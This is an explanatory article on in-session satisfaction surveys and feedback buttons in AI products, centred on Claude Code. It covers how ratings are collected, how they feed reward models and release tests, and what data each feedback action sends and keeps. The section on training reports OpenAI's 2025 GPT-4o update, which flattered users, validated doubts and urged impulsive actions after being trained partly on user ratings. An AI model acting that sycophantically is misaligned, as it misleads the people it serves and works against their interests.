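# In-session satisfaction prompts in AI products: how users are asked for ratings and what the ratings are used for

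## What a satisfaction prompt is and how assistants are improved

A satisfaction prompt is a request for a rating that appears inside an AI product while someone is using it. For example, Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, asks "How is Claude doing this session?" The question might appear after a programmer has read the changes it made to repair a failing test and before they type the next instruction. They can answer bad, fine or good, or dismiss the question and carry on. A session is one continuous stretch of work or conversation, so the answer has to cover everything since the start, including both good and bad edits.

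*Data usage*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, describes this survey as "a simple product satisfaction metric", unlike thumbs ratings or the reports that users send with the `/feedback` command. That contrast is hard for programmers to see, since all of these channels collect opinions about the same assistant. They can see some differences, such as what the user judges, who starts the exchange and what form the answer takes, but they usually can't see what the company does with the answer.

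### Ways of asking

In the most familiar kind of satisfaction prompt, users rate one response at a time. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Google Search and WhatsApp. Eight had no feedback tool. In many of the other 32, users could rate a particular text response, but the tools rarely covered images or an entire chat. The common control is an optional pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to the response. Pressing one often opens a small form with preset categories and a comment box.

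Other products have users compare responses. According to Google's feedback policies, Google AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, occasionally shows two responses to the same prompt and asks which one the user prefers. ChatGPT has done the same. In a post titled *Stupid Feature* on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained of having to pick a winner even when the two answers were practically identical or both wrong. The complaint is fair, because choosing between two responses ranks them without recording whether either was good, whereas a thumbs-down at least records that something went wrong.

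An older version of ChatGPT handled part of this better. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents its interface as of May 2023. When a user requested another response to the same message, the interface asked whether the new one was better than the first, worse or the same.

The session survey differs from all of these because it covers many turns at once (a turn is one user message and the model's response to it) and because it appears without the user having to look for a button. With feedback forms and commands, by contrast, the user decides whether to write and what to write about.

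| Way of asking | What the user judges | Who starts it | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs buttons | One response | User | Up or down, often with optional categories and comments |
| Side-by-side choice | A pair of responses | Product | A preference for one of them |
| Question after regenerating | The new response against the old | User regenerates, then the product asks | Better, worse or the same |
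| Session survey | The whole session | Product | A short scale, or a dismissal |
| Feedback form or command | Whatever the user chooses | User | Mostly free text |

Whether the user or the product starts the exchange affects whose opinions the company hears. A permanent button collects ratings from people who choose to press it. A survey also reaches people who weren't planning to comment, though many will dismiss it.

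Real use is less clear-cut than the table suggests. When Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay buyers and sellers, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs rated the AI's latest text or the AI feature as a whole. Some participants who had to report a serious problem, such as harmful content, initially skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. Some of them thought the thumbs only recorded a vote and led to no further options. Users may therefore be rating something other than what the company intended to measure.

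Two other features of Claude do not fit the scheme neatly. One lets organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan show their own surveys inside the product. According to Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*, the survey card appears at a natural break in the work, for instance after Claude has finished responding. This resembles the session survey, but the default questions are broader. One asks for the most valuable thing the person has done with Claude recently, and another asks what would break or slow down first if the team lost access. The answers go to the employer's administrators, not to Anthropic.

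The other awkward feature is that the product can start the exchange. In recent versions of Claude Code, the model can draft a feedback report, for example when a tool keeps failing or the user points out a mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation, a card shows the draft's title, and the user can review the draft, send it as written or dismiss it. Nothing reaches the company until the user sends it. Because the product also supplies the words, the user may contribute only a couple of keypresses. Such reports would cover the problems that the model detected and users thought worth passing on, a narrower range than what users would have complained about on their own.

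### Explicit feedback, behavioural signals and written feedback

Ratings provide limited evidence about satisfaction because few users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding chat tool at Google, followed 372 users for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Direct requests for feedback can also be disruptive, as Liu, Zhang and Choi point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Researchers and companies therefore also look at what users do and what they write to the model.

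The literature usually divides feedback into explicit and implicit, but papers define the two differently. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, count messages such as "thank you!" and "that's wrong" as explicit. Liu and colleagues used that paper's categories but called the same kinds of message implicit. Both labels are reasonable, because a user who types a complaint states it outright but was not asked for a rating.

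A division by channel avoids the quarrel:

- Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives through a rating control, a survey or a feedback form.
- A behavioural signal is something the user does for their own purposes, such as regenerating an answer or accepting a piece of code, from which an observer infers satisfaction.
- Written feedback is praise, complaint or correction that the user writes to the model in the conversation itself.

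In Meta's AI chatbot, users can hold a finger on a response and attach a heart to it. Under the definitions above, the heart is explicit feedback because the user picks a reaction from a control and attaches it to a particular response, as with a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these hearts implicit signals. There is some reason for that label, because people often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, much as they would with a friend.

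A user who types "thanks" to a model is giving written feedback, and researchers have drawn up rules for when it counts as praise. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds coding tests out of real conversations, counts gratitude as positive feedback only when it clearly refers to the usefulness of the previous answer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), on small models that learn from user reactions, is stricter. Its instructions for recognising a clear verdict exclude thanks for the effort rather than the result, as well as sarcasm, silence and moving on without comment. A user who writes "thanks anyway" and leaves would not be giving praise under either set of rules.

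Regenerating an answer is a behavioural signal, because the user presses the button to get another answer rather than to give feedback. The most obvious explanation is that the first answer was unsatisfactory, but the user may simply want more options, such as several possible names for a cat. If the product then asks whether the new answer is better, the user's reply is explicit feedback.

Rephrasing is common but harder to classify. Don-Yehiya and colleagues annotated a sample of chats by hand and found 101 instances of feedback. Only nine were positive, and the largest group, 37, consisted of users repeating or rephrasing a request. A user who writes "no, I meant the other file" has corrected the model, which is written feedback. But if the user only restates the request in other words, the failure has to be inferred, so the restatement is a behavioural signal even though it is text.

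### How a company trains and compares assistants

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a vast body of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, outlined its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the assistant's behavior depends heavily on which responses scored well.

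Training produces too many responses for people to score them all, so companies train a second model, the reward model, to do the scoring. In the usual method, as Cooper and Zafiroglu describe it, human raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm learns from their choices to predict how a rater would judge new responses.

The form of the original question carries through into the mathematics. For comparisons, a standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Han and colleagues used for a reward model that learned from annotators' preferences. It gives each response a score *r* and sets

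P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and if A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Comparisons alone therefore cannot teach the model that two responses to a prompt are both bad, which is the problem the forum user complained about. Thumbs ratings and emoji reactions apply to single responses, so a reward model can use them to estimate directly how likely a response is to receive a positive reaction. A reward model that predicts a user reaction is called a user signal model.

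Developers rarely rely on a single reward model. OpenAI says that it combines reward signals from various sources and considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, because a signal that does little harm at a low weight can change an assistant's character if its weight is raised.

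To check whether users are better off with a new version, a company can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version over the same period. This is better than comparing this month's ratings with last month's, because the users and their tasks may have changed along with the model. With enough users in each group, a difference in ratings that is too large for chance must come from the change of version. Before a release, OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test establishes which version users rate more highly, but not whether that version serves them better.

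The gap between the two is widest with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. A sycophantic assistant praises a weak business plan or confirms a suspicion it should question. In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to the company, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

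### Three uses of a rating

The simplest use of ratings is as a product statistic, such as the share of sessions that users rated good this week. A team watches this figure and investigates when it drops. A company can also use ratings to help decide whether to release a new version of the model, by comparing it with the current one. Finally, it can use ratings as a training signal, to help change the model itself.

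Some of these uses need more reliable data than others. If cheerful people always answer more often than grumpy ones, the weekly satisfaction figure is too high, but a sudden fall in it is still informative. A release decision needs more reliable data, because a difference in ratings between two versions has to reflect quality and not just charm. Flaws in the scoring matter most in training, which pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score, even when the score is wrong.

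A company can use ratings for one purpose without using them for the others. Anthropic rules out training on answers to the Claude Code session survey, but it could still chart them or consult them before a release. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as an additional reward signal for the GPT-4o update and as one of the measures in the A/B tests before its launch. Han and colleagues propose using their user signal model to train new versions and to check them before release. A company could use such a model only for the checks, in which case the ratings would train the user signal model but not the assistant.

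In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, the interface didn't say what would happen to feedback after the user sent it. Ratings can still influence an assistant even if the company promises not to train on them. For example, a company might build several candidate versions and release the one with the best ratings, which moves the product towards what users approve of.

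## How the prompts ask: timing, wording and frequency

A company that wants ratings has to get them from people who opened the product to do something else. It has to choose when to ask, how often, and which answers to offer. Most of these choices involve a tradeoff between getting more or better answers and annoying the user.

### The Claude Code survey

Whether a Claude Code user sees the session survey depends partly on chance. Anthropic's *Settings reference*, which lists the options users can put in Claude Code's settings files, defines `feedbackSurveyRate` as the probability that the survey appears when a session is eligible. The entry doesn't define "eligible", but it's fairly clear that nobody can have switched the survey off and that the user probably can't have seen it in the last few days. The second condition comes from a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, in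 which Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team told a user in late 2025 that the question shouldn't appear more than once every few days.

Claude Code users can set how often the survey appears in eligible sessions, from 0 (never) to 1 (every session). If they leave the rate unset, Claude Code uses one that Anthropic sets remotely, so the company can ask more or fewer people without releasing a new version. Customers who run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry don't receive the remote rate, and their default is 0.005, or 0.5%. Agnost AI, a software vendor, says 0.5% of all sessions get the survey, but Anthropic confirms that figure only for eligible sessions on those three platforms.

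At 0.5%, most people rarely see the question. If each of *n* eligible sessions has probability *p* of showing it, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each eligible session has a 0.5% chance of showing the survey (p = 0.005), a programmer has an even chance of seeing it at least once in 139 eligible sessions. At five sessions a day, that takes about 28 working days.

Showing the survey in 0.5% of eligible sessions still gives a company with millions of sessions plenty of answers. If one person in ten answers, two million eligible sessions would produce 10,000 surveys and 1,000 ratings. If an employer has 200 programmers who each run five eligible sessions a day, they would see five surveys a day in total and answer one every other day. An employer that wants useful figures of its own therefore has to raise the rate. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, enterprise administrators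 have been able to set it since version 2.1.76. Organisations that block non-essential traffic to Anthropic can also turn the survey back on and send the ratings only to their own monitoring system.

When the survey is randomly triggered, the question appears with numbered answers. An older version of Anthropic's documentation lists the possible responses as 1, 2, 3 or dismiss, with 1 as the lowest rating. The company can use dismissals to count the people who saw the question and declined to answer. The survey does not collect reasons for bad ratings, but a separate request to share the transcript may follow.

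Answering with one key is quick, but users can also submit a rating by accident while typing their next instruction. One commenter in the frontpage thread complained that the prompt could appear while they were typing a numbered to-do list, so that a list number became a rating. This mattered to the commenter because their employer had approved Claude Code on condition that nobody ever sent feedback. Anthropic later fixed a bug in which the survey took a single-digit reply as a rating if the user typed it just after a turn had finished. Stray keystrokes probably added more "bad" ratings than any other kind, because 1 means "bad", lists start with 1, and someone who replies with a single digit is often picking the first of several options that Claude has offered.

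Users can turn the survey off by setting the rate to 0 or by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` to 1, which works whatever the rate is. A team can put either setting in a file shared across a project, and an employer can apply it to the whole organisation. Broader privacy switches, such as `DO_NOT_TRACK` and `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, also turn the survey off. According to Anthropic, it is otherwise on with every provider, including the cloud platforms where Claude Code sends no usage metrics or error reports by default.

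Users have finer control over the feedback reports that Claude drafts, through a setting in Claude Code's `/config` menu with three options. On "notify", the default, a card appears when Claude has drafted a report, up to three times in a session. On "quiet", Claude still drafts reports, but the user sees only a count of them at the bottom of the screen. "Off" stops the drafting. A quiet mode would suit the survey less well, since a question about the current session is of little use if the user finds it a week later.

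### Drawing users or drawing sessions

Google began developing its Happiness Tracking Surveys, which run inside its products, in 2006. *HaTS* (Müller and Sedley, 2014) describes the method, which dozens of Google products use. Each week, a product invites a random sample of its users to take the survey. Nobody who has seen the invitation gets another for 12 weeks, so at most about 8% of users can get one in any one week.

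Google picks users at random, whereas Claude Code picks sessions. At a rate of 0.5%, a programmer with 50 eligible sessions a week has a 22% chance of seeing the survey that week, and one with two sessions has a 1% chance. Under Google's method, the two would have about the same chance, provided that both used the product in the week they were picked. Claude Code's pause of a few days between surveys changes little, since at this rate few people would see two so close together anyway. Picking sessions is a sensible way to estimate how many sessions go well, but picking users is better for estimating how many people are happy with the product, because a sample of sessions comes mostly from the heaviest users.

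The number of answers limits how small a change a team can detect. For a share near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence from *n* random answers is about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

Müller and Sedley often aim for 400 or 1,000 answers per period, which gives margins of about 5 and 3 percentage points. If the period is a week, 1,000 answers is about 143 a day, which gives a daily margin of 8 points. Weekly figures are good enough for following a redesign over several months.

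Claude Code's survey has a more urgent purpose. Cherny wrote in the frontpage thread that the ratings help his team spot and prevent incidents more quickly, and linked to a postmortem Anthropic had published. A team that wants to catch a faulty release the same day needs far more answers per day than one that reviews ratings weekly. It can get them from a very large user base or by asking people more often, which users complain about.

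### Choosing the moment

Ideally, a session survey would appear at the end of the session, when the user can judge all of it. But coding sessions often have no clear end. The programmer closes the terminal or goes to lunch, and doesn't see a survey shown after that. The product therefore has to show the survey during the session, which may be too early. In late 2025, some Claude Code users complained that it appeared at the very beginning of a session, before there was anything to rate. Cherny replied in the frontpage thread that this was a bug and should now be fixed.

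Experiments with coding assistants give some idea of when programmers tolerate an interruption, although the interruptions were offers of help rather than surveys. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested a feature that makes unrequested suggestions about code quality inside an editor from the software company JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it on their own work for five days and received 229 suggestions. Suggestions could appear at three moments:

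- when the developer had given the AI an ambiguous request;
- when the developer had just declined an edit by the AI;
- after a commit, when the developer had saved a set of changes to the project's history.

Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at breaks in the work, such as after a commit, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, such as after a declined edit. One developer who tried an early prototype said they separate writing code from optimising it, and want to review only once the code feels ready. The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the offers also differed. The assistant offered to review developers' changes after a commit, but offered more advice when they had just declined its edit.

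*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), another study of unrequested programming help, recorded 398 interventions. Programmers used 212 of them (53.3%) and ignored or didn't notice 138 (34.7%). The other 48 (12.1%) disrupted their work. Programmers engaged most often after changing several lines (73.1%), writing a comment in the code (69.2%) or running the program (66.7%). Breaks between subtasks were generally the best moments, but intervening at the end of every block of code was too frequent, and users ignored around half of those signals.

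The exception matters for session surveys because the obvious moment to show one is when the model finishes a response. The user often still has to read the changes at that point. Responses also finish many times in a long session, much as code blocks do. Programmers might welcome the question more after a commit or a successful test, but the results would then overrepresent sessions that had gone well. A survey shown after a declined edit would reach more unhappy users, and more of them would probably dismiss it. A random draw at least avoids tying the question to success or failure.

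Surveys written by Claude Enterprise administrators appear during breaks in the work, such as between tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic says the surveys never interrupt a running task.

Other products show prompts at worse times. One commenter in the frontpage thread was driving at about 70 miles per hour and had just used Google's voice assistant to change the destination in Android Auto. A few seconds later, a feedback request covered the name of the next junction and the distance to it. Another commenter was dealing with an urgent fault when New Relic, a monitoring tool, covered the whole screen with feedback requests several times within a few minutes.

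Emailing people later would avoid all this but produce worse answers. Müller and Sedley argue that people who answer well after the experience may remember it badly or let later events colour their judgement. The problem is greater for a coding assistant, because a programmer may have several sessions a day and won't recall a week later which ones went wrong. Asking during use can also reach people who are about to give up on the product and would probably ignore an email from its maker. At a rate of 0.5%, the survey will miss nearly all of these people, but a large enough sample will still include some.

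### Answers and follow-up questions

Thumbs buttons offer two answers, the Claude Code survey offers three, and Google's satisfaction question offers seven. With only two answers, someone who got a mediocre response has to exaggerate or say nothing. A middle option lets them answer truthfully, but other users can pick it to avoid thinking. Müller and Sedley call their midpoint "Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" instead of "Neutral" to make it less tempting.

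The middle answer on Claude Code's scale is "fine", which most people would use for an acceptable session. The scale therefore has one negative answer and two that are more or less positive. A mildly annoyed programmer has to overstate the annoyance or hide it, but could choose "Slightly dissatisfied" on Google's scale.

If a team scores "bad", "fine" and "good" as 1, 2 and 3 and averages the ratings, it treats "fine" as halfway between the other two. If users would place "fine" at 70 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good), the step from bad to fine would be more than twice as large as the step from fine to good. The team could avoid the problem by reporting the share of each answer.

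Google added smiley faces to its scale to make the survey easier to notice and get more people to respond. For *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley?*, researchers had people place each face on a scale from 0 to 100 so that the ones chosen would be evenly spaced. They also asked people what the faces meant to them, and the answers differed enough between candidate images to influence which faces Google chose.

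The wording of the question affects what people rate. Google uses "Overall, how satisfied or dissatisfied are you with [product]?", which names both directions and covers the whole product. "How is Claude doing this session?" also avoids suggesting an answer, but it directs attention to the model. If Claude fixes the code correctly and a broken test server then wastes an hour, one programmer could fairly answer "good" about Claude, while another might answer "bad" because the session was miserable.

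A rating alone doesn't explain what went wrong, so many designs add a text box. In Google's surveys, two open questions come right after the satisfaction rating, the first about frustrations and missing features and the second about what the user likes best. Müller and Sedley made the first box larger because people take the size of a box as a hint about how much to write. Between 40% and 60% of respondents answer these questions, even with the word "(Optional)" in front. In Google's experiments, that label improved the quality of answers without significantly reducing their number. A text box under a chatbot's reply would probably do worse, because Google's respondents had already agreed to take a survey.

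*Generative AI feedback*, part of Amazon's Cloudscape design guidance, recommends asking users for more detail only after a thumbs-down, in a small form they can dismiss. It advises keeping the questions short because the feedback "benefits the product teams and not users directly". This spares satisfied users a form, but it makes a low rating more work than a high one.

One commenter in the frontpage thread said that Microsoft Teams asks for a written explanation when they give a call two stars but not when they give it four, and suspected that many people choose four or five to get rid of the window. Someone replied that this was logical, since a call that worked needs no explanation. That's a good reason to leave out the text box after a high rating, but people can still choose a high rating to avoid it. Cloudscape's version should have less of this problem, because people can ignore the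 thumbs buttons and keep working, while Teams users have to deal with the window first.

Companies that want detailed reasons use longer formats. Google's *Provide Gemini Code Assist feedback* directs users of that programming assistant to a survey of about five minutes on the answers they got and the prompts they wrote. The surveys for Claude Enterprise take about 90 seconds, and three of the four default questions call for written answers. Anthropic also uses a tool called Anthropic Interviewer to conduct research interviews with people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. If someone takes part in more than one study, the company may compare their answers over time.

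| Prompt | Limit on repeats | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session survey | Random draw, and no more than once every few days | Three options |
| Report drafted by Claude | Three cards per session by default | Send, edit or dismiss a draft |
| Claude Enterprise survey | Each survey once per user | Mostly free text |
| Google's Happiness Tracking Survey | One invitation in 12 weeks | Seven options, then further questions |

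### Sending unhappy users to a button

In Anthropic's chat apps, the model can mention the thumbs-down button in its replies. This behaviour comes from the system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before each conversation. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *System prompts* instructed Claude to respond normally to someone who seemed unhappy or was rude, then tell them that it couldn't learn from the current conversation but that they could press thumbs-down to send feedback to Anthropic.

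The company has since softened this instruction. Under the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude "can" mention the button to people who seem dissatisfied, or when it refuses to write malicious code for someone with a legitimate purpose, such as security research.

The advantage over a random survey is that users hear about the button just when they have something specific to report. But satisfied users get no such reminder about the thumbs-up, so the number of complaints partly depends on how often the model mentions the button. When Anthropic changes "tells them" to "can" in the system prompt, thumbs-down ratings might fall even if the answers are no better. Anyone comparing ratings before and after a new model would need to check whether the prompt also changed.

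According to Anthropic's *Managing user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off thumbs ratings for all its members, so some unhappy users can't give one.

### Complaints about being asked

The best-known complaint about the Claude Code survey is issue 8036 on the project's public bug tracker, titled "Please stop asking me to provide feedback". The person who filed it called the question nagging and distracting and asked for a way to turn it off, as quoted in FeedBagel's *Bug Report*. The people who joined the discussion were annoyed enough to post, so their number isn't a measure of how common the annoyance is, but they gave specific reasons for it.

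Frequency was the most common complaint. One user on frontpage reported seeing the survey four times in a day, even after Anthropic had said it was cutting back. At a rate of 0.5%, that would almost never happen by chance. Cherny confirmed that the survey had been appearing too often because of a misconfiguration. He said his team had fixed it, and explained how to turn the survey off with an environment variable or a settings file.

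Several people were dissatisfied with this remedy because they wanted a button in the prompt itself to turn it off permanently. Cherny had said that answering was optional, but one person objected that the prompt has already interrupted users by the time they decline. The criticism is reasonable, and Anthropic could presumably add such a button, since it offers "Don't ask again" on the request to share a transcript that may follow a rating.

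Such a button is only useful if it stops the prompt from returning. In January 2026, users complained in another Hacker News thread, *Claude keeps nagging about "Help improve Claude" inspite of previous decline*, that a different prompt kept returning after they had declined it. A member of the Claude Code team replied that the prompt shouldn't keep appearing and that he was investigating why the product didn't remember the refusal.

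Irritation can also distort the ratings. One commenter in the frontpage thread recommended always giving the lowest score to prompts like this one, and another said they give Teams calls two stars because of the feedback window. Such ratings measure annoyance with the survey, and they become more common as the company asks more often. A team that prompts users more often to investigate a suspected problem could therefore lower its own scores slightly.

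Other users object that they get nothing back. In *Introducing* (Benenson, 2026), a programmer complains that the survey answers go to Anthropic and users never see the totals. He often couldn't tell whether Claude was performing badly or his own code was to blame, and he built Code Canary, which independently collects programmers' ratings of coding assistants. If Anthropic published daily totals, more people might see a point in answering, but those who give the lowest score out of spite could also see the effect.

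## What is sent, how long it is kept and whether it trains models

Anthropic usually has a user's code before the Claude Code survey appears, though some people avoid the survey because they don't want to hand over their code. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, but it sends every prompt over the network to the model, along with the code that the model reads. In a chat app, the conversation is also on the company's servers before anyone gives feedback. Giving feedback therefore mostly affects how long the company keeps a conversation and what it may do with it.

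When a user gives no feedback, the type of account and its settings determine how long a conversation is kept and whether it trains models. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) let people on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company could train models on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they allow this and for 30 days if they refuse. It normally keeps business accounts' data for 30 days too, and doesn't train on it by default. Only some kinds of feedback override these rules for the conversation they concern.

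The table shows the rules for individual users. The Claude Code rows follow Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026.

| Action | What the company gets or stores | How long | Training | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering or dismissing the Claude Code survey | The rating or dismissal | No period given | No | Ignore the survey or turn it off |
| Agreeing to share the transcript afterwards | The conversation and session log, including code | Up to 6 months | No | Choose "No" or "Don't ask again" |
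| Sending a `/feedback` report | The full conversation history, including code | 5 years | Not ruled out | Don't send one, or disable the command |
| Pressing a thumbs button in Claude | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes | Don't press it |
| Pressing a thumbs button in ChatGPT | The entire conversation | No period given | Yes, even after opting out | Don't press it |

### The survey and the transcript request

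When a user answers the survey, Anthropic records the rating and nothing from the session. Anthropic promises not to train on survey answers, but if the user's account settings allow training, it can train on the session itself, whether the user answers "good", answers "bad" or ignores the question. Someone who wants to keep their code out of training has to change the account setting.

After the rating, Claude Code may display a separate question: "Can Anthropic look at your session transcript to help us improve Claude Code?" If the user chooses "Yes", the program uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (helper models that handled part of the work) and the raw session log from the user's disk. A programmer who answers "bad" because Claude kept editing the wrong file can choose "Yes" to show Anthropic where Claude went wrong without writing a report.

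Before the upload, Claude Code removes text that matches known patterns for API keys and tokens, which programs use to identify themselves to other services. It leaves source code and file contents as they are. A customer's name in a test file would therefore be uploaded, and a password that doesn't look like a standard key probably would be too.

Anthropic keeps shared transcripts for up to six months and says it can't use them to train its models. If someone who has refused training says "Yes" to sharing, Anthropic may keep the session about six times as long as usual. For someone who has allowed training, the shared copy has stricter rules than the ordinary record of the same session, which Anthropic can keep for five years and train on.

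Claude Code users can check what a transcript contains before they agree to share it, because by default the tool stores session transcripts on their machine for 30 days as plain text, in `~/.claude/projects/`. However, *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a Substack post about the data that coding assistants collect, says Anthropic has no web page where users can view the Claude Code transcripts on its servers. The same seemed to be true of OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini.

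### Reports sent with /feedback

The `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, which Anthropic keeps for five years. Users can also create an issue in Claude Code's public GitHub repository.

Before it changed its terms in August 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to delete feedback transcripts after 30 days, because they could be sensitive, and not to train generative models on them. By that autumn, it was keeping them for five years and had removed the promise about training from the page. The company now says it may use them to improve its "products and services", which could include training.

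The `/feedback` command sends the entire conversation, as Anthropic's 2025 documentation already described under the command's earlier name, `/bug`. Claude Code Digest (2026), an unofficial newsletter, warned in March 2026 that the command "now" does this, and sensibly advised companies with strict confidentiality rules to disable it. The longer retention period and the missing promise about training were better reasons for concern than the full transfer.

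A programmer who wants Anthropic to look into a bad session might therefore do better to wait for the survey. If they share the transcript there, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months and can't train on it. If they send the same session with `/feedback`, Anthropic keeps it for ten times as long and hasn't ruled out training on it. But the survey rarely appears, and only `/feedback` lets the user describe the problem.

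### Thumbs ratings in Claude and ChatGPT

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude rates one response, but Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). If someone asks Claude about a medical test and later gives a thumbs-up to a recipe in the same chat, Anthropic stores the medical questions too. *Feedback Triggers Full Conversation Storage*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of companies' terms, describes the same rule in Anthropic's privacy policy and warns that users may not realise how much of a conversation a rating covers.

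The stored copy leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with their other conversations. Removing the ID offers less protection when the conversation itself identifies the user, for example because they pasted in their CV.

Anthropic may use the stored conversation for research and training. OpenAI has a similar rule for ChatGPT, which applies even to people who have opted out of training. If they give feedback, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The opt-out still covers their other chats.

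Anthropic is less direct about people who have opted out, but its rule on thumbs ratings makes no exception for them, so the rule presumably applies to them too.

There is a reasonable case for storing the conversation, because a thumbs-down is of little use to a developer who can't see the response or what led to it. But this only justifies letting the company read the conversation, not train on it. Anthropic can study but not train on the transcripts that Claude Code users share after the survey. Either company could do the same with thumbs ratings from people who have refused training.

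### Does "Dismiss" count as consent?

In September 2025 a blogger who had opted out of training suspected that the Claude Code survey was a way around the opt-out. The blogger feared that Anthropic's rule on thumbs ratings also applied to the survey. If so, typing 1, 2 or 3 would release the whole session for training, and typing 0 to dismiss the question might too.

A day later the blogger tested this and published the result as *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt*. After they typed 0 to dismiss the prompt, Claude Code displayed a message thanking them for their feedback and for helping to improve Anthropic's models. The post paraphrases the message because it disappeared after about two seconds. The blogger concluded that Anthropic treats a dismissal as feedback, that this might put the session's privacy at risk, and that the only safe response was to ignore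 the question.

The suspicion was reasonable at the time because Anthropic had changed its training terms only weeks earlier, and its Claude Code documentation from that autumn didn't mention the survey. Users who wanted to know what data a rating shared could find only the rule for a different button.

The test was weaker evidence than the blogger thought, because it showed only that Claude Code displayed a thank-you message after a dismissal, not that the program had sent or released anything. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic showed the same message after every answer and nobody considered how it would look after a dismissal. The thumbs rule also doesn't fit well, because it applies when someone rates a response, and a person who dismisses the survey hasn't rated anything.

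Anthropic later wrote in its documentation that it records only the number or the dismissal, collects no transcript and can't use the answer for training. It mentions "Dismiss" by name, so the rule covers the case that worried the blogger. This version of the documentation still calls the feedback command `/bug`, so it probably dates from before the end of March 2026.

The May 2026 version adds the request to share a transcript. Anthropic also had to narrow its sentence about not collecting session data, which now applies to "the rating prompt itself", because users can now send a transcript right after rating if they choose "Yes". Under this wording, dismissing the survey doesn't send the session to Anthropic or change the user's training preference.

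The documentation doesn't show what the software did in September 2025, before Anthropic had described the survey there. The documentation could also change again, as the rules for feedback reports did. But I know of no evidence that Anthropic ever collected a session because someone dismissed the survey.

### Similar controls with different rules

The blogger's mistake is easy to make because the controls look alike. A user can rate a Claude Code session "bad" or press thumbs-down in the Claude app with a single keypress or click, and either way tells Anthropic that its model did poorly. The survey sends Anthropic one number, while the thumbs-down lets it keep the whole conversation for years and train on it.

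People can overestimate or underestimate how much data their feedback sends. The blogger avoided a survey that, under the current rules, sends only a rating. Other people may press a thumbs button casually because they think it also sends only a rating. The second mistake is more serious because it can expose a conversation the user wanted to keep private.

Anthropic has two help articles titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumer accounts and one for business accounts, and the default differs between them. Neither article covers the session survey in Claude Code, so users of that product also need its separate documentation.

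The problem extends beyond feedback buttons. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports on a Stanford study which found that leading AI companies use people's conversations for training, and it calls for clearer policies. For ratings, a short notice next to the control would help more than a better policy page, because few people will look up a policy before rating a response. OpenAI's help pages show a ChatGPT feedback form with a notice that the company may use the current chat for training. Anthropic could add a line to the survey saying that it sends only the rating.

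### Business accounts

Companies often pay for business accounts partly to keep their data out of training. By default, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on what business customers send or receive. Feedback can change that default, and the two companies differ in who has to act.

One employee's feedback can allow Anthropic to train on a business customer's data. According to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on chats and coding sessions if a customer explicitly reports feedback or bugs, for example with the thumbs button. If a lawyer pastes a draft contract into Claude and gives the summary a thumbs-up, Anthropic may keep the conversation, including the contract, for up to five years and train on it, even if the lawyer's firm never agreed to training in general. The account's owner can prevent this by switching off the "Rate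 chats" setting.

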